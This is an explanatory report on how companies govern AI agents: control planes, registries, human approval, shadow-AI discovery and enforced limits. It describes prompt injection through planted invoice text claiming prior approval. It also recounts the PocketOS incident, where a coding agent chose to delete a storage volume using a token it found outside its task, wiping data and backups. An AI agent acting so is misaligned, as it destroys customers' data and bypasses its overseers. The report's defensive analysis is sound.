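# How companies keep control of AI agents: management tools, human approval and the limits of senior oversight

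## AI agents in a company and the tools for managing them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software, often many in a row. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, write code, update customer records and prepare payments. Since 2025, software firms have also sold products for managing agents, usually called control planes. A control plane is separate software that lists the agents, sets their permissions, records their actions and can stop them. Even with a control plane, whether a company controls its agents depends on what each agent can access and whether the people who oversee it can tell a bad action from a good one.

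### What an agent does

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a program turns the model's output into actions, tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model for its next output. A tool is a function that the agent can use, such as a file search or an email program. A tool call is one request by an agent to another program, for example to send a message, read a file or make a payment. An agent affects the company's systems only through tool calls, so most controls sit between the agent and its tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

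*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes the result ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes what directs the work ("systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage"). A company must choose a definition before it can count its agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* offers a test based on behaviour: the software calls a language model, runs a loop that turns the output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines meet this test.

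The rest of this report uses the example of an invented firm with 20,000 employees, where an agent reads each supplier invoice, looks up the order and the supplier's bank details, and proposes a payment. The agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, and 10 of them are wrong, for example because an invoice is a duplicate or a fraudster slipped an account number into an email. Nobody knows in advance which 10 are wrong. A clerk who approved every payment without reading it would be right 99% of the time, but the firm would send 2,500 wrong payments over 250 working days.

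### Whose access the agent uses

The payments agent needs access to the finance system, which can be either delegated or its own. With delegated access, the agent works on behalf of an employee and uses that employee's permissions. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps someone organise an inbox. An agent with its own access has separate credentials and permissions, like one that sorts incoming support tickets without anyone asking it to.

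Delegated access is convenient but easy to do badly. If the payments agent runs on a clerk's login, it can reach whatever the clerk can reach, including systems that have nothing to do with invoices. The logs will also list the clerk as the payer. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that nobody who reads those logs later can separate the agent's actions from the person's. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own identity, even when it works for somebody. Security staff can then cut off the agent without affecting the employee's access. Microsoft (2026) announced this option in November 2026 for agents on employees' computers.

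### Why controls for staff and ordinary software fit badly

Companies have had decades to work out who may do what on their systems. Their methods are designed for employees, who join, change jobs and leave, and for ordinary programs, which run for months after someone installs them. Oswal and Cadeddu give three reasons why agents differ from both.

Agents are created and shut down quickly, and one may exist only for a single task. If a person has to register each agent before it can start, staff will skip the step or, if it delays them too much, run the agent somewhere else.

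A model also chooses the agent's actions, picking the tool and filling in the details at the moment of each call. A security team therefore cannot list every operation the agent might request by reading its code, as it can with an ordinary program. The risk usually lies in the details of the call. For example, a network rule that lets the payments agent connect to the bank doesn't limit whom it may pay or how much.

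Almost anyone can create an agent, because all it takes is the ability to send requests to a model. This leads to shadow AI, meaning AI tools and agents that staff use without the company's approval or knowledge. A company therefore has to search for agents as well as list the ones it already knows about.

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds a product of this kind, and they state that their paper is not an evaluation. Their case therefore rests on its logic, which is stronger for some agents than for others. The trouble with the payments agent is that a model composes each payment. Its lifespan and origin cause little trouble, because it runs every day and the finance department set it up on purpose. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that simple checks inside the agent are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody will ever need proof of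 what it did. An agent that pays suppliers fails at least the last two conditions.

When Microsoft announced its control plane, Agent 365, however, it recommended managing agents the way a company manages people, with the same infrastructure. ServiceNow (2025), which sells software for running office and IT work, had promised much the same six months earlier. But the vendors' products don't treat agents exactly like people. Microsoft, for example, gives agents a separate kind of identity, partly so that IT and security staff can tell them apart from people.

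### Three forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. The point where the agent waits for approval is called an approval gate. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the agent acts without anyone watching.

| Form of oversight | An ordinary payment | The 10 wrong payments |
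|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Waits for a person's approval | A reviewer can refuse them before any money moves |
| Human on the loop | Goes out at once, in view of a person | The person may step in, if quick enough |
| Full autonomy | Goes out at once | The firm finds out later, perhaps from a supplier or an auditor |

Researchers divide the range more finely. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) sets out five levels and names the user's role at each: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) has a scale closer to office work. At the lowest level, an agent only retrieves and summarises. At the next three levels, it drafts something for a person to carry out, prepares an action for a person to approve, and carries out reversible or low-risk actions within a budget. At the highest level, it runs high-impact work,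 and the company must formally accept the risk, monitor continuously and have strong means of undoing any damage.

Both scales have a person monitoring the agent at the highest level, but real deployments may have no one doing this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found six, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents often start on a trigger such as a new email and finish the task without human involvement. For many enterprise agents, the public documents did not show whether a company could monitor individual runs. A firm using such an agent may believe it has a human on the loop when the agent is fully autonomous and its actions are only logged.

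The term "human in the loop" also causes confusion. According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), many systems with this label actually work the other way round, with a person making the decisions and the AI giving advice. For example, a clerk might work through invoices with the help of an AI's recommendations. If an agent instead prepares the payments and the clerk can reject them, the clerk sees only what the agent puts forward and has much less reason to open the invoice.

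How often an agent must ask for approval is also independent of how much it can do, according to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy but little power, while one with many tools that keeps checking with its user has a lot of power but little autonomy. A company can therefore remove an agent's tools or require approval for its actions, and it can mix forms of oversight within one agent. The payments agent might pay small invoices from known suppliers by itself and wait for a person to approve everything else.

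### Who answers for the agent

When a wrong payment goes out, several people are responsible. The reviewer who approved it answers for that one decision. The agent's owner is the named employee responsible for the agent, in this firm the head of accounts payable. She answers for its purpose, what it may do, and whether 10 errors a day is tolerable. Above her, the chief financial officer answers for the whole payment process, including whether it has enough reviewers. The board is responsible for making sure that the executives have a working system and that bad news reaches the board. "Senior management" covers both the executives and the board, but only the executives manage day-to-day operations.

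Each level in this chain gets its authority from the level above and reports back to it, and the information loses detail on the way up. The reviewer sees an invoice on the screen, while the board may get one line in a quarterly report.

Software makers have built the lower part of the chain into their products. Microsoft's *AI 012*, a page of security guidance, requires every agent identity to have a sponsor when it is created. The sponsor is a human who is accountable for the agent's lifecycle and access. The guidance warns that without one, nobody is accountable when an agent accumulates permissions or behaves oddly during a security incident. Microsoft's terms can be misleading, though. In *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, "owners" are technical administrators and "sponsors" are the business people who answer for the agent, so the head of accounts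 payable would be a sponsor. Microsoft separates the two roles so that overseeing an agent does not require excessive permissions. That is sensible security practice, but the accountable person may then depend on somebody else to change anything. Requiring a sponsor also does not ensure that the person named has the time or knowledge to do the job.

### What a control plane does

The term comes from computer networks, where the control plane decides which way traffic should go and the data plane carries it. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* applies the same split to agents: they run their tasks and use their tools in the data plane, and the control plane above them sets the rules. For keeping agents under management's control, five functions matter most:

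- A registry lists the company's agents, with each one's owner, permissions and purpose.
- Permission rules allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person, and software enforces them.
- Records show what each agent tried to do, what the control plane decided and what followed.
- Approval gates hold an action until the right person has approved or refused it.
- An emergency stop lets an authorised person halt an agent in the middle of a task.

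Oswal and Cadeddu describe how these fit together in their own system. Suppose the payments agent is about to pay a supplier $8,000. It first sends a request to the control plane, which identifies the agent from a short-lived credential. This credential depends on verified facts about the running program, not on a name the agent supplies. The control plane then checks whether anyone has stopped the agent and whether the payment follows the rules. Finally, it permits or refuses the payment and writes the decision to a record that an outsider can check.

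The rules can be simple. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) reports a demonstration in which ServiceNow allowed a customer service agent to make refunds below $25. An $18 refund went through, but the control plane blocked a $40 refund because it was over the threshold for human review. The vendor's demonstration shows that the function exists, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with 1,000 payments a day.

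These controls have to run outside the agent. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* explains that monitoring and intervention must still be available when the agent behaves unpredictably. Oswal and Cadeddu write that checks inside the agent's own program are the most common kind but structurally the weakest, because they can fail along with the agent and because the same team edits both under the same deadlines.

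The separation has drawbacks. Every action must wait for the control plane's decision, and if the control plane breaks down, the safe response is to refuse every action, which halts every agent it governs. Failures can also go unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that one of their components for verifying records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based only on the absence of errors, and it produced none because it was disconnected.

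Products sold under the same label have different features. IBM's list of capabilities includes routing requests between agents and managing their memory, which is closer to running agents than to restraining them. In *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, Dunlap (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether companies should manage their agents through control planes or through orchestration frameworks, the software that coordinates agents' work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that some enterprise platforms offer no way to stop a single agent, so the company must stop all of them or withdraw the deployment.

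### How the market arose

Microsoft made the term "control plane" familiar, but Workday and ServiceNow announced products for managing AI agents earlier. In February 2025, Workday's *The Next Generation of Workforce Management is Here* (2025) presented a central system for managing a company's agents, both its own and those from other firms, as an extension of personnel software. ServiceNow released AI Control Tower on 6 May 2025, with a function for assigning human managers to agents. Microsoft announced Agent 365 on 18 November 2025 and called it "the control plane for AI agents". It listed five capabilities (registry, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security), none of which was human approval of individual actions.

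On 4 December 2025, Forrester, a firm that analyses technology markets, published a post dividing agent software into three planes: one for building agents, one for fitting them into business processes, and one for governing them, whoever made them. Forrester called existing products early and uneven, and expected a clearer market within 12 to 24 months. In March 2026, Forrester's Leslie Joseph was still comparing the field to dial-up internet, with products arriving faster than the standards they need.

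Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. The licence covers people who manage, sponsor or use agents, so a firm that needed one for each of its 20,000 employees would pay $3.6 million a year at list price. The release covered agents with delegated access and agents that work behind the scenes with their own access. Support for agents that take part in a team's work was still in preview, as was the link to agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. On 5 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which began as a monitoring tool, now spanned discovery, governance, security, observability and financial measurement. By July, Forrester's survey of the market listed 33 vendors, according to Airia (2026), which is one of them. In October, ServiceNow added AI Passport, a signed credential that sets out an agent's identity, permitted actions,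 the systems it may use and its accountable owner.

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Microsoft did not say in the announcement how many of those agents have an owner who monitors them.

### Who operates these tools

The people who use agent management tools are mostly IT and security staff. Managing agents in Microsoft's product requires an administrator role in the Microsoft 365 admin center, and the overview Microsoft published during the preview makes IT administrators responsible for monitoring agents, enforcing policies and resolving issues. The November 2026 announcement divides the work the same way: IT manages ownership and lifecycle, security contains the risk, and business leaders see AI's costs and returns. IBM lists a wider group of users, including developers and the operations teams that deal with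 compliance.

Executives usually get a summary. Microsoft's *Agent value insights in Agent 365 Dashboard* (2026), a roadmap entry, describes a view for business leaders that shows the estimated hours of work that agents assisted and the types of work. In the invented firm, the chief financial officer might read that the agent handled 22,000 payments last month, along with the estimated hours of work. About 220 of those payments were wrong, but the officer could not tell that from an estimate of hours. Lower in the company, the administrator who can stop the agent probably cannot tell a bad invoice from a good one. The head of accounts payable can, but she may not have the role needed to stop the agent.

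## Finding every agent and naming its owner

The head of accounts payable can answer for the payments agent because her department set it up. If a clerk installs an agent to reply to suppliers and tells nobody, no one at the firm oversees it. A control plane alone does not solve this because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, it cannot detect an agent that never connects to it. The company has to search for such agents, and the traces to look for depend on how each agent was introduced.

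### Agents that staff declare

Some agents are easy to find because building or publishing them creates a record. Agents that staff make with Microsoft Foundry, Copilot Studio or Agent Builder automatically join the registry in Microsoft's Agent 365, according to Microsoft's guide to connecting existing agents. For Foundry, a tool for professional developers, Microsoft says this happens to published agents, so an agent that a developer is still testing may reach real data before it appears in the registry. Developers who build agents with other companies' tools can connect them by adding Microsoft's code.

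*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes an approval step for agents that staff want to share. An administrator reviews the agent's abilities, permissions and access to data, then publishes or rejects it. This step covers only the agents that staff submit.

A declared agent may also attempt things nobody expected. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses and records any action it has no definition for, so that an operator can decide whether to define it. The record has one row per type of action, because a refused agent may keep retrying and otherwise fill the table. It keeps the names of an action's details, such as "amount" or "recipient", but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store.

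### Agents on cloud platforms

Developers also build agents on services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, which keep their own lists of agents. Agent 365 copies these lists into its registry through a function called registry sync. According to Microsoft's instructions, an administrator sets this up by choosing a platform and a region and entering a credential.

Registry sync finds agents only where the administrator knows to look. To set it up, the administrator enters the region where the agents run and, for Google, the project identifier. If a team has its own Amazon account that nobody has connected, that team's agents don't appear in the registry. Registry sync would also miss a home-made program that calls a model from an ordinary rented server, because the platform doesn't list it as an agent.

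To find programs like that, Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the company's code, its records of what is running and the credentials it has issued. A running program that holds a credential but matches no known code is a much bigger worry than agent code that nobody ever ran, which is harmless. They have built this search as a separate tool but have not yet added it to their running system.

Registry sync also creates a security risk. The Amazon key must allow its holder to run and delete agents as well as list them, so a thief could use it to delete the company's agents there. The Databricks connection needs administrator access to the workspace. In November 2026, Microsoft announced connections that need no stored key, for platforms that support them.

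### Agents inside bought software

A company can acquire an agent without building or installing anything if a supplier adds one to a product the company already uses. The simplest way to find such an agent is through the supplier's own declaration. Microsoft publishes a list of its partners' agents. Separate columns show whether Agent 365 can register each agent and whether it can observe the agent's activity, so a company may not be able to see what a registered agent does.

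When a supplier doesn't declare its agents, the company can watch for software that requests access to its data. Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026), in *How Microsoft Does IT*, explain that Microsoft's IT department keeps new outside apps switched off by default. Employees cannot grant an app access to company data themselves and must request apps from IT. This catches new products but may miss an agent added in an update to a product whose access IT approved years ago.

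### Agents on employees' computers

Staff can install an agent on a work computer in minutes. The company can then detect it from the program running on the machine or from its network traffic. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* describes detecting agents on Windows devices with Defender, Microsoft's security software, and Intune, its device management software. A Shadow AI page shows which devices are running OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that works on the user's own machine. Administrators can also block the common ways it runs. Microsoft said it would next detect two coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

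This kind of detection depends on recognising particular products, and an agent that an employee wrote as a short script has no product name to search for. Network controls may reveal the script by its traffic to an AI service, but only if that traffic passes through them. Neither method detects an agent that runs on an employee's private laptop and works on invoices the employee forwards to it.

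### What Microsoft has released

Much of this was unfinished when Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reported in July that the registry had begun to list local agents, including shadow agents. Microsoft fully released local detection in Defender in October (*Now generally available*, 2026).

| Function | On 1 May 2026 | Since then |
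|---|---|---|
| Registry | Released | Local agents added by 21 July |
| Registry sync | Preview, for Amazon and Google | Salesforce and Databricks added by mid-June, still in preview |
| Detection of local agents on Windows | Preview, for OpenClaw only | Released on 29 October |
| Blocking of local agents | Preview, for OpenClaw only | In November, a preview that keeps the whole device away from company data |

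Microsoft planned the full release of registry sync for July, according to its roadmap. In November, it still labelled its newest additions previews. One gives agents from other platforms their own identities in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, with the rollout due to finish in December.

Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, found that almost all the device-management news from Microsoft's November conference was about previews or private previews, and he would not put the private ones in a rollout plan. Microsoft says in its instructions for registry sync that previews are not meant for production use. A company that bought Agent 365 in May to find shadow AI on its laptops therefore relied on a preview for almost six months. The function is now generally available, which means that Microsoft supports it, but this does not show how many agents it misses.

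### What a registry entry needs

Once the company has found an agent, it needs enough information to manage it. An entry for the payments agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | Nobody answers for the errors |
| Purpose | Propose payments for supplier invoices | Nobody can tell when the agent strays from its job |
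| Identity | A credential that no person or other agent uses | Logs do not show who acted |
| Permissions | Read invoices and orders, propose payments | Security staff cannot spot excess access |
| Data reached | Supplier bank details, invoices, orders | After a leak, the firm cannot tell what the agent exposed |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Access outlasts the need for it |

Pozin and Baroudi list many of these as registry fields, including the owner, a description, permissions, and access to data and tools. They do not mention a review date. In a footnote, they add that the fields vary with the platform and with how someone built and registered the agent, so some entries are incomplete.

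Software can fill in an agent's permissions by reading them from the company's systems, but a person has to decide what the agent is for and accept responsibility for it. The purpose and owner fields are the most important, and a person should confirm them instead of letting the system list whoever created the agent as its owner.

### Why shared credentials hide who acted

Suppose the payments agent shares one login with two other finance agents, and $8,000 goes to a fraudster. The log shows the login, which any of the three could have used. If security staff disable the login, all three agents stop.

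An agent can also run with the credentials of the employee who built it. Pozin and Baroudi warn that the agent's tools then act as that employee, which may give other people access they should not have. If a finance administrator built the payments agent this way, a junior clerk could use it to open records he is not allowed to see. Microsoft's security software lets staff search for such agents, although that function was in preview in May.

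Giving each agent its own identity solves this only if the control plane verifies that identity instead of accepting a name the agent supplies. Oswal and Cadeddu's system does verify it.

*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, a security vendor. Only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey measured confidence and did not test the companies' logs.

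### When the owner leaves

If the payments agent has its own credential, it will keep proposing 1,000 payments a day after the head of accounts payable resigns, but nobody will be responsible for them. If it runs on her login, it will stop when IT closes her account, and suppliers will go unpaid.

Microsoft's IT department has different rules for different agents. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* explains that the company deletes an individual's agents when that person leaves. An agent that belongs to a team stays for as long as the team keeps confirming that it is accountable for the agent. Powers and colleagues give more detail:

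- The general policy requires two owners for each agent, one of them a full-time employee.
- Microsoft does not enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which have no files and take no actions, because taking one over carries little risk.
- An agent attached to a group lasts only as long as the group.
- An automated workflow can tell managers and co-sponsors that an agent's owner is leaving.

Deleting a personal agent that sorts one employee's inbox is fine, but deleting the payments agent would cause an outage, so the firm needs a deputy who already understands the work. Reassigning the agent automatically is quicker, but the new owner may never have heard of it.

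Before the launch, Microsoft promised in a presentation that rules coming in May would expire inactive agents, flag ownerless ones and block risky ones. According to Pozin and Baroudi, the initial release had only two standard rules. One deployed Microsoft's own agents, and the other reassigned ownerless agents, starting with those from Agent Builder.

An agent without an owner can also miss essential maintenance. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* announced that support for an older registration method would end on 15 June 2026. Agents that relied only on that method would stop working unless somebody registered them again, and nobody would have been responsible for doing this for an agent without an owner.

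### How Microsoft manages its own agents

Microsoft has described its experience in several places, including *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026). In April 2026, Powers and colleagues counted more than 500,000 apps and agents enabled at the company, which has about 200,000 employees. In their slides, they also acknowledged "partial blind spots" in monitoring and auditing agents.

By August, Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Administrators used the registry to find ownerless, unused and duplicate agents. There were too many to review by hand, so they used automated rules and bulk actions, and looked first at agents with risky permissions or connections. Staff still had to check the registry for accuracy and resolve discrepancies with the teams behind the products.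 One manager found the technology easier than getting IT, security and business teams to look at the same facts every week and act on them.

Registered agents can still fall out of compliance. Microsoft expects newly registered professional agents to meet its policies within 14 days, but it has found that agents tend to lapse later, when the policies, measures or deadlines change.

These accounts come from Microsoft, which sells the product, so they are weak evidence that the product works. The admissions are more persuasive because Microsoft had little reason to invent them. Neither the slides nor the August article gives the number of ownerless agents before or after the registry came into use.

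### Published figures on shadow AI

Security vendors have published larger claims about companies in general. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) takes its headline finding from Reco, which sells software for finding such tools. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) adds Reco's average for small companies: 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees. There is no reason to think that this rate holds for the invented firm of 20,000 people, where it would mean 8,280 tools. *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by Veeam, another vendor, in which 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said that automated AI workflows were using sensitive data without full oversight.

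None of these figures is independent, and none counts agents without an owner. Reco's "AI tools" may include chatbots that take no actions. The figures make it plausible that shadow AI is common, but a company can't use them to work out how many agents it has missed.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

A company can make its own estimate of how many agents it has by comparing two lists. Suppose the invented firm's registry lists 300 agents, a scan of its network traffic finds 400, and 240 appear in both. The firm has found 300 + 400 − 240 = 460 different agents.

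Of the 400 agents in the scan, 240 were in the registry, which is 60%. If the registry contains 60% of all the firm's agents, and that comes to 300, the total is 300 / 0.6 = 500. The same calculation in one step is:

300 × 400 / 240 = 500

About 40 agents are therefore on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being in the registry makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear in the scan. This is rarely quite true. An agent that IT set up is probably in the registry and probably also runs on a network that the scan covers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Agents that neither the registry nor the scan can reach are a bigger problem, because the estimate leaves them out entirely. If another 200 agents run on private laptops beyond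 the reach of both, the estimate stays at 500 while the true total is 700.

The estimate can also be too high. If the registry mostly covered laptops and the scan mostly covered cloud servers, the overlap might be only 30 agents, and the formula would give 4,000. If staff missed 40 of the 240 shared agents because their names didn't match, the estimate would rise to 600. Both lists should cover the same period, because some agents exist only briefly, and use the same definition of an agent.

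Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the differences between sources are more useful than any single list. Here, 160 agents appear in the network traffic but not in the registry, so the firm should look for their owners first. The other 60 are in the registry but not in the traffic, so they may have stopped running or may run where the scan cannot detect them.

The firm can test its estimate by searching one department thoroughly, interviewing staff and checking every computer. The estimate implies that the two lists together contain 92% of all agents. If the search finds 50 agents and only 35 were on either list, the lists cover 70% of that department's agents. If the department is typical, the firm has about 660 agents, and about 200 are still unknown.

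## Limiting what an agent can do

The firm's registry may list the payments agent's permissions as "read invoices and orders, propose payments", but the list does not stop the agent from doing anything else. Software has to block all other actions. Writing the limit into the model's instructions is easier and appears to work most of the time.

### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

Suppose the payments agent's instructions include "Never pay more than $10,000 without approval". The model receives that sentence as text, along with the invoice, the order and any emails the agent has opened, and all of it affects the output. If the model outputs a payment of $40,000, the surrounding program turns it into a tool call without checking the amount against the instruction.

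A good model will nearly always follow an instruction to get approval for payments over $10,000. But if the agent handles 50 such payments a day and the model ignores the instruction once in 1,000 cases, the agent would make about 12 of them without approval over 250 working days. An attacker can raise that rate. They might add a line to an invoice saying that the finance director has already approved it, and try different wordings until one works. Security specialists call this prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model will read in order to change what the agent does.

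An enforced limit is a check in ordinary software, such as a program that reads the amount in the tool call and refuses any payment above $10,000 that nobody has approved. The check gives the same result however persuasive the invoice is. Instructions are still worth writing because an agent that rarely attempts forbidden payments interrupts people less, but the firm shouldn't rely on them to prevent a loss.

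### One payment through an outside check

Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane puts a check of this kind between the agent and its tools. For a payment of $8,000, a careful version would work like this:

1. **Identity.** The check verifies the agent's own credential.
2. **Permission rule.** The check finds the rules for this agent and this type of action. It takes the facts it needs, such as the supplier's account number, from the finance system instead of trusting the agent's request.
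3. **Decision.** The check allows the payment, refuses it or sends it to a person. If no rule covers the action, it refuses.
4. **Execution.** The check holds the bank credential and sends exactly the payment it allowed.
5. **Record.** The check writes down the request, the rule and the decision before the payment goes out, and adds the bank's reply afterwards.

Execution is the easiest step to get wrong. An agent that holds the bank credential can pay without asking for approval. Even if it asks first, it could change the amount between approval and payment. The firm also needs to record the payment before sending it, so that if the connection fails halfway, it still knows that a payment may have gone out.

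Some products run the check inside the agent's own program. In April, Microsoft (2026) described a governance toolkit that hooks into the extension points of popular agent frameworks, such as LangChain's callback handlers, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents. However, such a hook covers only the calls that pass through the framework. An agent that can also run commands on the computer may reach the finance system without triggering the hook.

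The firm can test the check every morning by sending a payment it should refuse, such as $10,001 to a test supplier. A log without refusals is weak evidence that the check works, because the agent may have behaved well or the check may be broken.

### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data

The check also has to cover every credential the agent can find. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms, learned this when an AI agent wiped its database and backups. This happened on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Most of the public details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

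The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, instead of stopping to ask for help. It searched PocketOS's code for a way to do this and found an access token (a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use a service) in a file unrelated to its task.

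PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the same token worked for every operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes. Crane said Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token.

The agent then deleted the volume with a single command, which gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reproduces. Railway did not ask for confirmation or restrict the token to the staging environment. Railway stored each volume's backups inside that volume, so the command deleted both the live database and its backups. The incident took nine seconds, and the most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

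| Step | Limit that would have prevented it | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent set out to delete storage | A rule that sends every deletion to a person | PocketOS, if its tools allowed it |
| It found the token | Storing tokens where the agent cannot read them | PocketOS |
| The token allowed deletion | A token that can only change domains | Railway |
| The token worked on live data | Separate tokens for staging and live systems | Railway |
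| The deletion took effect at once | A delay, or confirmation by a person | Railway |
| The backups went too | Copies in a separate account, under another credential | PocketOS or Railway |

The third and fourth rows are examples of least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. These limits don't require anyone to foresee the agent's plan. An agent with a token that can only change domains cannot use it to delete a database, whatever its reason for trying. If Railway offered no narrower token, PocketOS could not have narrowed the one it had, but it could have tested what that token allowed.

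Many websites make users type "DELETE" to confirm a deletion. This slows down a hurried person but not an agent, so the confirmation has to come from a person through a channel the agent cannot use. A check that covers only named tools might also have failed here, because the agent used a general-purpose command for sending web requests. The check would have had to read the contents of the command to find the deletion.

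Afterwards the agent produced a text that Crane described as a written confession. The text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything. Crane also had an interest in stressing Railway's part, but Railway's response fits his account. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full, and widened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. None of the limits in the table helped recover the data.

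### Microsoft Execution Containers

On an employee's computer, the operating system can enforce some of these limits. Microsoft (2026) introduced its product for this, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June and released it in full on 7 October. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states the principle that "an agent cannot be its own security authority."

Its example is a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's code, and may also need to read the live server's configuration, but it should not change that configuration. Without a boundary, the agent might change it anyway as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. With MXC, a developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations the agent may use, and the container is meant to block everything else. The agent cannot change the list to give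 itself more access.

A Russian news report gives more detail: Antipov (2026), in *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки*, explains that a policy can cover four things:

- the folders an agent can open
- whether it may read or write in them
- incoming and outgoing network connections
- the use of windows and other parts of the graphical interface

The lightest container restricts individual processes and suits coding agents, which run many short commands. A heavier one, available only on Windows 11, gives the agent its own account and desktop, so it cannot access the employee's clipboard or the windows the employee has open.

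Developers also choose whether to contain the whole agent or only parts of it, such as its plugins or the code the model writes. If they contain only the code, the rest of the agent keeps whatever access it had.

MXC has three modes, according to Antipov:

- **Enforcing** mode blocks forbidden actions.
- **Learning** mode blocks them too, and writes each attempt to a report.
- **Permissive** mode lets them go ahead and records them.

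Permissive mode is for working out what an agent needs. A developer lets the agent run, reads the record, permits the necessary resources and then turns on blocking. Because this mode protects nothing, the run should use test data, and someone has to remember to switch modes afterwards. The record may also include resources the agent used but didn't need. If PocketOS had recorded its agent this way, the record would have included the file with the token and a connection to Railway, and an administrator who approved everything in it would have allowed the deletion.

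Even in enforcing mode, MXC might not have prevented the deletion. The token was in the company's code, which a coding agent has to read, so the agent could have found it unless somebody had blocked access to that particular file. A network limit could have blocked all access to Railway. But if the agent needed Railway for its task, a list of permitted destinations would have allowed deletions as well as harmless requests.

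Microsoft's announcement doesn't show how well the containers withstand an attack. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Microsoft warned in the preview's documentation against treating MXC's profiles as security boundaries. InfoQ also points out that agents in standard containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Running them safely often requires a separate virtual machine. In October, Antipov described MXC's version of this, the MicroVM, as experimental.

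Central management also lagged behind the release. On 9 October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that administrators would "soon" be able to manage these containers through Intune. This was still in private preview on 20 November, according to *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026). The preview lets an administrator block access to a folder, make it read-only or allow both reading and writing, for all known agents that support MXC or for particular ones. A company outside the preview had to rely on the limits each agent's developer had chosen or find another way to impose its own.

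### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Three days after the release of MXC, Microsoft's chief executive made a broader argument for controls outside the model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that engineers could trace a traditional program's behaviour to a specific piece of code, but cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or to particular numbers inside the model. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions, and the companies remain responsible for those actions, whatever the model's maker has promised.

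Nadella concludes that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Another firm may supply the model, but the company using it should decide what the model can access and do. He proposes treating models as insider risks, the way security staff already treat employees with access to important systems. Any capable insider, even one without malice, can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control.

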